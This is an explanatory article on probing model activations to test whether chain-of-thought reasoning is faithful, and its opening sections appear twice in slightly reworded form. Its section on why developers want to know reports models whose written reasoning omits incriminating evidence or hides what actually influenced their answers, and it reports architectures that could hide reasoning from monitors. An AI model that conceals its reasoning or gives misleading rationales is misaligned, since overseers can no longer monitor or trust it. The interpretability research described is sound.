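# Using linear probes and sparse autoencoders to locate and remove information in chain-of-thought reasoning

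## What does it mean to look for reasoning inside a model?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. When asked a question that takes several steps, it often writes out the steps before giving an answer, and researchers call this written working a chain of thought. The chain of thought may be a record of how the model reached its answer. But the model also does a great deal of arithmetic on long lists of numbers that doesn't appear in the text, and the answer could come from that arithmetic without depending on the written steps.

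Some researchers therefore examine the numbers inside the model. One of their tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a chosen value from the model's internal state. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites that state as a sum of a few learned directions. Once researchers find where a value is stored, they can remove or replace it and check whether the model's answer changes.

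### One sum, answered twice

In the problem "A = 3 + 4, B = A + 5, what is B?", the answer is 12, and the value of A, 7, is an intermediate result. In a reasoning run, the model writes something like "A = 3 + 4 = 7, B = 7 + 5 = 12". In a direct run, the model is instructed to answer immediately and writes only "12". It may have computed 7 internally, or it may have reached 12 some other way, such as by adding 4 and 5 first, but the output is the same in both cases.

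Models can do a fair amount of reasoning without writing anything down. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) describes an experiment in which models had to solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing out the steps. Models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) mostly failed, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, roughly ten times the size, got more than half the problems right even at five steps. So a right answer after two easy written steps is weak evidence that the model needed to write them.

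To say where a 7 could be in either run, we need to know how the model processes text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each vector then passes through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer adds its output to a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can keep different information in different directions. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. From here on, "activation" means the state of this vector at one layer and one position.

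Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes into the stream at another, and in models of this kind it can only read from its own position and earlier ones. The other part, a small feed-forward network (MLP), works within a single position. Leaving out some scaling, and writing $x_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activation that enters layer $\ell$ at position $t$,

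$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\left(x_1^{(\ell)},\dots,x_t^{(\ell)}\right) + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

where the last term depends only on what stands at position $t$ once attention has written there. At the top of the stack the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts again.

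### Two routes from an early step to the answer

Suppose the model has written "A = 3 + 4 =" so far in its reasoning. At the last equals sign, its layers have produced an activation that makes "7" the most probable next token. The value can then reach the final answer in two ways.

Information about the sum can reach later positions by two routes. In the text route, the software appends "7" to the text, and the token enters the model at the bottom layer, exactly as if the user had typed it. Later positions can then attend to it. In the activation route, the activations at the equals sign and at the "3 + 4" in the question are still in place, so attention heads at later positions can read them directly, whatever token came next. Both routes use attention, but only the text route passes the information through the choice of a visible token.

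The text route is narrow, since a vector of thousands of numbers is reduced to one token, but it can return a value to the first layer, which attention can't do. In the equation above, nothing on the right-hand side comes from a layer higher than $\ell$, so a value computed in layer 20 at the equals sign is available at later positions only from layer 21 upward. Once the model writes that value down, later positions can use it from layer 1. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue from this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point, which makes the text a kind of working memory. The argument is sound for transformers of the ordinary design. Its only limitation, I think, is that it concerns long computations and doesn't show whether a given model needed a given line.

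## What does it mean to look for reasoning inside a model?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. When someone asks it a question that takes several steps, it often writes out the steps before answering, and researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The chain of thought may be a record of how the model reached its answer, as readers tend to assume. But the text doesn't show the large amount of arithmetic the model does on long lists of numbers, and the answer could come from that arithmetic rather than from the written steps.

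Some researchers therefore examine the numbers inside the model. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen value from the model's internal state. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites that state as a sum of a few learned directions. Once researchers find where a value is stored, they can remove or replace it and check whether the model's answer changes.

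### One sum, answered twice

In the problem "A = 3 + 4, B = A + 5, what is B?", the answer is 12, and the value of A, 7, is an intermediate result. In a reasoning run, the model writes something like "A = 3 + 4 = 7, B = 7 + 5 = 12". In a direct run, it follows an instruction to answer at once and writes only "12". That output doesn't show whether the model computed 7 internally or reached 12 some other way, such as by adding 4 and 5 first.

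Models can do a fair amount of reasoning without writing anything down. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) tested whether models could solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing out the steps. Models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) mostly failed, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, roughly ten times the size, got more than half the problems right even at five steps. So if a capable model writes out two easy steps and then answers correctly, this is weak evidence that it needed them.

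A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can store different information in different directions. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. An activation is the state of this vector at one layer and one token position.

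Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes into the stream at another, and in models of this kind it can read only from its own position and earlier ones. The other part, a small feed-forward network (MLP), works within a single position. Leaving out some scaling, and writing $x_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activation that enters layer $\ell$ at position $t$,

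$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\left(x_1^{(\ell)},\dots,x_t^{(\ell)}\right) + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

where the last term depends only on what stands at position $t$ once attention has written there. At the top of the stack the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process starts again.

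### Two routes from an early step to the answer

Suppose the model's reasoning has reached "A = 3 + 4 =". At the last equals sign, the model's layers produce an activation that makes "7" the most probable next token. The value 7 can then reach the final answer in two ways.

Information can reach later positions by a text route or an activation route. In the text route, the software appends "7" to the text, and the token enters the model at the bottom layer, as if the user had typed it. Later positions can then attend to it. In the activation route, attention heads at later positions can directly read the stored activations at the equals sign and at the "3 + 4" in the question, whatever token came next. Both routes use attention, but only the text route passes the information through the choice of a visible token.

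The text route carries little information, since it reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to one token, but it can return a value to the first layer, which attention can't. In the equation above, nothing on the right-hand side comes from a layer higher than $\ell$, so a value that layer 20 computes at the equals sign is available at later positions only from layer 21 upward. Once the model writes that value down, every layer can use it at later positions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point, which makes the text a kind of working memory. The argument holds for transformers of the ordinary design, but it applies only to long computations and doesn't show whether a given model needed a given line.

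An experimenter who blocks one of these routes leaves the other open. Suppose the experimenter changes the written "7" to "8". The question still contains 3 + 4, and the activations at the equals sign still encode 7. If the model still answers 12, it either used the value from those activations or recomputed it from the question. Suppose instead that the experimenter leaves the text alone and erases every trace of 7 from the activations at the equals sign. The next token in the text is still "7", so the model recovers the value when it processes that token. In both cases, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the intermediate result doesn't matter.

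### Faithfulness, and three claims that are easy to confuse

The property in dispute is usually called faithfulness. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take their definition from Jacovi and Goldberg: reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The best-known failure of faithfulness is post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after it has settled on an answer internally. But Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning isn't always unfaithful. A model might work out an intermediate result, 7, and then the answer, 12, while it processes the question, and afterwards write both down correctly. The written reasoning would be post-hoc but still accurate.

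Faithfulness is hard to measure directly, so experiments test narrower claims. For the running example they are these:

- The intermediate result is decodable. A probe can read 7, rather than some other number, from an activation, on problems that played no part in the probe's training.
- The model uses it. Put an 8 where the activation held a 7, and the answer moves from 12 to 13.
- The written step drives the answer. Write "A = 8" in the chain of thought, and the answer moves from 12 to 13.

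None of these implies the next. For example, an activation may hold a 7 that no later layer uses, and a model may use a 7 in a direct run, where there is no written step.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used almost the same sum: A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A, what is B? In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on any activation before the written steps read A correctly in 49% of test problems and B in 22%. Once the steps had begun, the best probes reached 100% for A and 95% for B. The earlier 22% is probably little better than guessing. When the equations were given in the other order, probes for the final answer before any writing scored 17.8% or 17.9% in six of nine models, which looks like the score a probe gets by favouring the most common digits.

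That is evidence about decodability. To test whether the model uses the information, the researchers took the reordered version, held the text fixed, and copied in activations from a run on a different problem. This could change the answer to the other problem's answer when they copied the activations over the written equations, but had little effect when they copied them over the question. They conclude that the chain of thought is faithful in this controlled setting. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model uses the written text than that it uses these activations. An activation at a written "5" contains the vector for the token "5" among other things, so swapping it changes both the text as later layers receive it and anything hidden there. Kudo and colleagues concede that hidden states mix information in this way.

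Saying that a model uses a written step can mean that it needs the step or that it follows the step. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models of up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of two-choice questions, then edited the reasoning behind the correct answers. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Flips were more common when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. On one task, spotting anachronisms, the flip rate then exceeded 50% for every model. That was also the task where written reasoning helped accuracy least. So a model may not need its written steps but still follow them when they are altered. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders and report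 that internal features that matter to the answer do not always appear in the written reasoning.

### Tests that change only the text

The 2023 experiments either lacked access to activations or did not use them. Lanham and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, cut its chain of thought short after each sentence, and asked for an answer. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. The model's answers could depend on the written reasoning even when it barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, written reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet that set ranked second of the eight for how often the answer depended on it.

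In another test, a second model wrote a plausible mistake into one sentence, and the assistant continued from there. The ranking of the tasks was almost the same. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with strings of dots to test whether the extra token positions alone let the model do useful hidden computation, but accuracy did not rise. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did, as one would expect if the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning.

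Turpin and colleagues (2023) altered the prompt instead. As Lanham and colleagues describe the experiment, the worked examples before the question pushed the model towards a particular answer. The model's answers shifted towards that answer, but its chain of thought gave some other reason and never mentioned the examples' influence.

These tests showed that written reasoning can mislead, and that how much a model relies on it varies enormously with the task. The main question they leave open is what causes the results. Suppose the model still answers 12 after its reasoning is cut short. It may have had 12 in its activations before it began writing, or it may have computed 12 only when the cut forced it to answer immediately. Only the first is post-hoc reasoning, and we can't tell from the output which one happened. An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is also ambiguous, because the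 model writes the remaining steps afresh and may correct the error in the text.

A changed answer is also hard to interpret. In an unedited run, the text route and the activation route both carry a 7. The edit makes them conflict, so the result shows which route prevails in a conflict that doesn't occur in the unedited run.

Hint tests measure something different. A chain of thought can omit a hint that influenced the answer and still influence the answer itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes examples that a hint test had classed as unfaithful, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. The same reasoning can therefore fail the hint test and pass this one. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged the underlying difficulty that they had no separate way to understand the model's internal process,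 so they could not compare the written reasoning with it.

### Why developers want to know

Companies now use chains of thought as a safety measure. An automated monitor reads what a model writes before the model acts and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as an intention to cheat on a test. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this might work. On hard tasks the model may need to write its reasoning down, for the architectural reason above, and on easier tasks it may tend to do so anyway. The first reason is stronger, because when a task does not require written steps, harmful reasoning can take place in the activations while the text looks innocent.

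In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can infer properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model answers questions about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer, and evaluators check the replies against known labels.

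Under ordinary conditions, with no instruction to evade the monitor, most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought that omitted or weakened the evidence, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. It persisted in a few tests because the planted material changed Astra's answers while Astra wrote a rationale that seemed independent of that material. OpenAI still monitors chains of thought, but concluded that auditing techniques need to go beyond reading them.

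The architecture may also change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers several safety experts' alarm at the reported use of looped transformers in Astra. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. A value can therefore return to a lower layer without appearing in the text, which weakens the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text.

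## How does a linear probe show where an intermediate result is held?

Suppose researchers want to know whether the 7 in "A = 3 + 4 = 7" is already present at the second equals sign, before the model writes it. They collect the activation at that position from thousands of similar problems, label each with the true value of A, and train a linear probe to predict the label. They leave the model unchanged and test the probe on new problems.

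### Training a probe

The label can be anything researchers can work out for every problem. Arithmetic is convenient because a short program can generate the problems and all their intermediate results. It helps if the problems share one layout and differ only in their numbers and variable names, so that "the equals sign before A's value" is in the same place in each.

The researchers then run the model and save its activations. This is mostly routine, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports that, for one family of models, a standard software option returns the residual stream between layers with a final normalisation already applied to the last entry. That entry therefore can't be compared directly with the others.

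The usual classifier is logistic regression. For ten possible digits it has ten weight vectors $w_0,\dots,w_9$ and ten offsets $b_0,\dots,b_9$, and it turns an activation $x$ into a probability for each digit $k$:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} \exp(w_j \cdot x + b_j)}$$

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make $-\log p(y \mid x)$ small on average, where $y$ is the true value. The probe's reading is the digit with the highest probability. For example, suppose the scores $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ for 6, 7 and 8 are 1, 3 and 2, and all the other scores are far lower. The exponentials of these three scores are about 2.7, 20.1 and 7.4, so 7 has probability 20.1/30.2, or about 67%, and the probe reads 7.

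A simpler probe needs no iterative training. It averages the activations for each of two labels and takes the difference. Marks and Tegmark introduced it as mass-mean probing in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), where the two labels were true and false statements. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses the same probe to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, with the formula

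$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad g(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations for the two labels, and the probe predicts label 1 when $\theta \cdot x$ is positive.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that activations have only two entries. They average (5, 3) when A is 7 and (3, 2) when A is 8, so $\theta$ is the difference, (2, 1). Both averages give a positive $\theta \cdot x$, so a threshold at zero would label nearly everything 7. A researcher can put zero between the two groups by subtracting the midpoint of the averages, (4, 2.5), from every activation. A new activation of (4.5, 3.5) then becomes (0.5, 1). Its score is 2, so the probe gives 7 a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88.

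Logistic regression often classifies better than a mass-mean probe, which uses the difference of means. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, and mass-mean probes were reasonably close. But the most accurate direction isn't necessarily the one the model uses to store the value. Logistic regression can adjust its direction to cancel noise shared by several entries of the activation, whereas the difference of means follows how the average activation changes with the label. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that mass-mean probing identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. The choice of probe matters more when researchers edit activations along the direction they have found.

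### Drawing the map

One probe covers one layer and one position. To find where a value is stored, researchers fit a separate probe for each combination and arrange the test accuracies in a grid. The grid below uses invented accuracies for A in the running example, where guessing scores 12%.

| Layer | "4" in the question | Equals sign before the written "7" | The written "7" | Equals sign before "12" |
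|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 99% | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% | 100% | 35% |
| 2 | 12% | 14% | 100% | 12% |

The column for the written "7" is the least informative, because the token itself enters the model there and a probe can read it from the first layer onwards. At the equals sign just before it, the probe's accuracy rises from 14% to 99% between layers 2 and 20, so the sum becomes readable somewhere in that range. But the model is about to write "7" at that point, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming word rather than a stored sum.

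Maps like this use many probes. A study of hidden-vector reasoning described below fits 896 for problems with seven inputs. The highest of hundreds of scores will be slightly too high by chance, so a careful researcher picks the best layer on one set of problems and reports its accuracy on another. Jiang notes that when many layers score 100%, the "best" layer depends only on how the software breaks ties.

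### What a probe can score without the value

A probe that predicts one of ten digits can score more than 10% by always guessing the most common digit, so the right baseline is the frequency of the most common label, which can be very high. In one of Jiang's tasks, the label was the number of open brackets at each point in a piece of Python code. Only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred, and ordinary accuracy differed by up to 55 percentage points from balanced accuracy, which gives every label equal weight.

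Leaks between the training and test data can also inflate the score. Activations from one chain of thought resemble each other because they share a question and much of the same text. If a researcher pools activations from many positions and splits them at random, activations from the same chain end up in both sets, and the probe can score well by identifying the problem. Keeping all the activations from each problem in the same set prevents this. To check for leaks, the researcher can shuffle the labels among problems, so that all the activations from one problem get the same wrong value, and repeat the whole procedure. If there is no leak, the probe should do no better than the baseline.

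The probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they invented a task with no linguistic content. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined

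$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved the score on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear, though the linear probe also memorised many of the random tags.

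Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored well partly because it made the word's identity easier to read.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks as random labels on inputs, but each word must keep the same tag every time it occurs. No probe can learn tags that change at random from one occurrence to the next, so such tags can't be used to test for memorisation. The equivalent in arithmetic would be to give every sum an arbitrary digit, so that "3 + 4" always has the label 2. A probe that recognises the sum could learn this label from the training data, but it would fail if none of the test sums appeared in training. Testing only on new sums therefore guards against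 the same kind of memorisation.

None of these controls detects a probe that does the arithmetic itself. Suppose the activation stores 3 and 4 as lengths along two directions, but the model has not added them. Addition is a linear operation, so a linear probe can compute the total $s = 7$ from the two lengths. If it gives each digit $k$ the score $ks - k^2/2$, 7 gets the highest score. The probe would work even on sums it had never seen, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that A was computed by the model rather than the probe. Jiang makes a similar point about bracket depth, which is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. A probe can easily compute the depth from any activation that holds the two counts.

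### Multi-step arithmetic, before and during the reasoning

Kudo and colleagues posted their arithmetic study in December 2024 and published it in the Findings of EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They generated problems at five levels of difficulty, varying the number of steps, the order of the equations and whether one equation was irrelevant. Every value was a single digit. Each of the nine models saw three solved examples at the same level and then wrote its own steps. With few exceptions, the models got nearly all the problems right.

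For each level, they trained one logistic-regression probe per token position, layer and variable, on activations from 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others. No expression appeared on both sides: if "1 + 2" was in the training problems, it was in none of the test problems. They then took the best accuracy at any layer and position before the reasoning began, and the best after that point. The results for Qwen2.5-7B at four of the levels were:

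| Example problem | Value | Operations needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
| | C (not needed) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| | A | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
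| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Before the reasoning began, probes could perfectly read values stated in the question. They read values that took one operation to compute less accurately, and on values that took two or three, they did little or no better than always guessing the most common digit. During the reasoning, probes could read every value needed to find A, which is what every question asks for. Probe accuracy on each value rose a few tokens before that value appeared in the text.

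Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute their intermediate results during the reasoning rather than while reading the question. This is convincing for the final answers, but for the one-step values it depends on the accuracy threshold. They counted a value as derived once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy, and also tried thresholds between 85% and 95%, but no early reading of a computed value came near that range. In Qwen2.5-32B, a probe could read B in the two-step problem before the reasoning 67.4% of the time, far above guessing. The model may have computed B in only some problems, or it may have narrowed B down to a few digits in all of them. The probe may also have done some of the adding. The problems also contained subtractions, and a probe that always adds would get most of those wrong, so this can't explain the readings of 100%, but it might partly explain those of 50%.

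Before the reasoning begins, probes read C, which the model doesn't need, almost as accurately as B, which it does. In Qwen2.5-32B they read C slightly better, at 64.4% against 62.8%. The large difference appears only once the model starts writing, and the model writes down B but never C. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the low accuracy for C may reflect an efficient mechanism that doesn't derive unnecessary values. But the results are also consistent with a model that partly processes every equation in the question and then makes some of the values readable by writing them out.

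The format of the reasoning also affects how much probes can read in advance. In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, the solved examples showed only final answers, so the model answered directly. It got 77.8% of the two-step problems right. Before it answered, probes could read B 69.1% of the time and A 40.8%, compared with 50.5% and 17.9% when the examples showed full written steps. A low probe score before a written chain of thought therefore doesn't show that the model can't compute the value without one.

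Probes can also help trace mistakes. When Llama3.2-3B, the smallest of the nine models, wrote a wrong value for B, the probe had often read the correct value at an earlier position. In one case B was 4 and the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may confuse a computed digit with a digit from the question because it represents the two in neighbouring directions, but they didn't test this.

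### What the interventions add

Kudo and colleagues tested the final answer by copying activations between runs, a technique known as activation patching. They also applied it to the intermediate results, replacing one block of activations at a time. Each block covered one equation and four layers.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could read B from the activations over "B = 2 + 3" in the question about half the time, but replacing those activations had almost no effect on the "5" that the model later wrote in "B = 5". Replacing the activations over the written copy of "B = 2 + 3", just before "B = 5", changed the "5". In some other model families, replacing the activations in the question did have a weak effect.

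When the model wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it could have taken the value from "B = 5" or recomputed it from "B = 2 + 3". Only replacements over "B = 5" had a strong effect, so the model appears to look up the most recent statement of the value rather than repeat the sum. This is better evidence than a probe could give, because a probe could read B at several of these positions.

The lack of effect from the question is harder to interpret, because the model could still recompute B from the written copy of "B = 2 + 3". The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the early value when it can see the written equation, but not whether it would use that value in a direct run.

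Training can also affect which layers a probe can read a value from. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer transformers from scratch, some to give only an answer and others to write out steps first. One task was to find which of several entities had the highest or lowest value of some attribute. In the answer-only models, probes couldn't read the answer in the early layers and their accuracy rose gradually towards the output, while in the models that wrote out steps, probe accuracy was high at every layer. The steps had already put the values to be compared into the text, so much of the computation was done before the first layer processed it.

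### Intermediate results that never appear as text

If probes could read intermediate results only around the time a model wrote them down, they might only be detecting the text. A model that reasons without text is therefore a useful comparison. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies CODI, a method that trains one model in two modes. In the first mode, the model writes out its steps before answering, and in the second, it produces six hidden vectors instead. Training pushes the model's activation just before the answer in the second mode to match the one in the first.

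The main model was a transformer with three layers. It had to start with the first input, then repeatedly multiply by the next input and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, which the model never writes out. The last step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

Liang and Pan nonetheless found the intermediate result at all six hidden steps, where their linear probes came close to perfect accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing among the 50 possible values. They trained and tested the probes only on problems that the model had answered correctly, so the maps describe successful runs. The probes may have memorised some answers, because the intermediate result depends on the first two inputs, which have only 2,401 possible combinations, and Liang and Pan used about 5,000 problems per sequence length. Unless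 they kept those combinations apart, many would occur in both training and test problems. But the finding also has support from a second test, in which they applied the model's own output layer to the activations at the hidden steps. On average, it gave the correct intermediate result a probability of between 36% and 71%.

They then tested which hidden steps the model used. They changed the second input so that the model answered wrongly, then restored activations from the original run one position at a time. Restoring the marker just before the hidden steps brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first hidden step recovered around 80%, and restoring the second recovered around 70%. Restoring the later steps recovered no accuracy, even though a probe could accurately read the intermediate result there.

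A second experiment shows that the model can use information in the later hidden steps, although the first result suggests otherwise. Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the marker, the hidden steps and the closing marker, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. They then unblocked one position at a time. Accuracy was 94% with only the third hidden step available, 80% with only the fourth and 28% with only the sixth. Restoring one of the later steps probably failed because the earlier steps still carried the wrong value and the answer position could also attend to them.

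The hidden steps didn't always contain every intermediate result. On problems with two intermediate results, most training runs produced a model in which both were readable. On longer problems, usually only the last one or two were. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result disappeared from the hidden steps. They attribute this to the information often lost when taking remainders after division by 50. If the next input is 10, for example, multiplying by it leaves only five possible remainders, so the model can discard most of the earlier information. Multiplication loses no information when the number is prime, so the model must keep track of the whole history.

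CODI shows that a model can build up an intermediate result without writing it down. But the evidence comes from very small models that learned one artificial task with the help of written steps during training, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose language model also builds up intermediate results that are missing from its chain of thought.

### Progress through a long chain of thought

Linear probes can also predict labels other than values in a calculation, such as how far a model has got through its reasoning. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) collected one chain of thought for each of about 25,000 mathematics questions, divided each one into ten equal parts, and trained a linear probe to predict which part a token came from. On three models with up to 4 billion parameters, accuracy was between 27% and 36%,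 compared with 10% for guessing.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues kept chains longer than 16,000 tokens out of training, and on these the probes' accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. We would expect this if the probes relied partly on counting tokens, because a probe that can read how many tokens have passed and has learned the typical chain length will do fairly well on typical chains and badly on unusually long ones. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may partly reflect token position and expected length. To show that a model tracks its progress in solving the problem, one would need chains in which progress doesn't match token position, such as those where the model abandons its first approach halfway through and starts again.

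### Readable but unused, or present but unreadable

High probe accuracy shows where a probe can read a value, but the model may read it somewhere else or not at all. A value can also stay readable in the residual stream long after the model has finished using it. Jiang compared the layer where probes were most accurate with the layer where deleting the probe's direction hurt the model's performance most. In every pretrained model in the study, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the most sensitive layer, so a researcher who chose which layer to edit by probe accuracy would have missed that layer.

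A dark area is also inconclusive. The value may be at a position that the researcher didn't test, or the probe may have had too few examples. The value may also be stored in a form that no linear probe can read. Hewitt and Liang note that other researchers have favoured more complex probes for this reason. Suppose a model records whether A is odd or even in two entries of an activation, which have the same sign when A is odd and opposite signs when A is even. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, the average activation is zero for both odd and even A, so a difference-of-means probe has no direction to use, and logistic regression does no better than guessing. A later layer could still recover the information because its feed-forward network is nonlinear.

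## Is the final answer already present before the reasoning is written?

Kudo and colleagues' probes could barely decode the answer to a two-step sum before the model began to write, as we would expect if the model needs the written steps to do the sum. But a model can probably answer immediately whether a soldier at Iwo Jima could have owned an iPhone, and it will still write out reasoning if the prompt asks for it. Cox and colleagues looked for the answers to questions like this just before the model started writing, and then tried to change them.

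### Reading the answer before the first written step

They used five instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period?
- Social Chemistry: is an action, such as "keeping things clean", acceptable?
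- Sports Understanding: is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?
- Logical Deduction: does a statement fit a description, such as the order of three books on a shelf?

Each prompt contained four worked examples with written reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers saved the activation at the final colon and labelled it with the answer the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. They built a difference-of-means probe for each layer from 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others. Because they shuffled which option was A and which was B, a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

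They scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen "no" question. If two "yes" questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1, the "yes" question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best layer's AUC and the average change in the models' accuracy when they reasoned in writing rather than answering directly.

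| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Average change in accuracy | +1.2 points | −0.2 points | +9.4 points | +9.7 points |

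The AUC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 cases. The researchers chose the best layer by its score on the test questions, which inflates the AUCs a little, but not enough to explain values near 1.

Logical Deduction is the exception, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on this task on average, though only slightly more than on Sports Understanding. Cox and colleagues infer that on this task the models work out the answer while they write. The same method does much worse where the models have more left to work out, which suggests that such a probe would not find an "answer" in every prompt.

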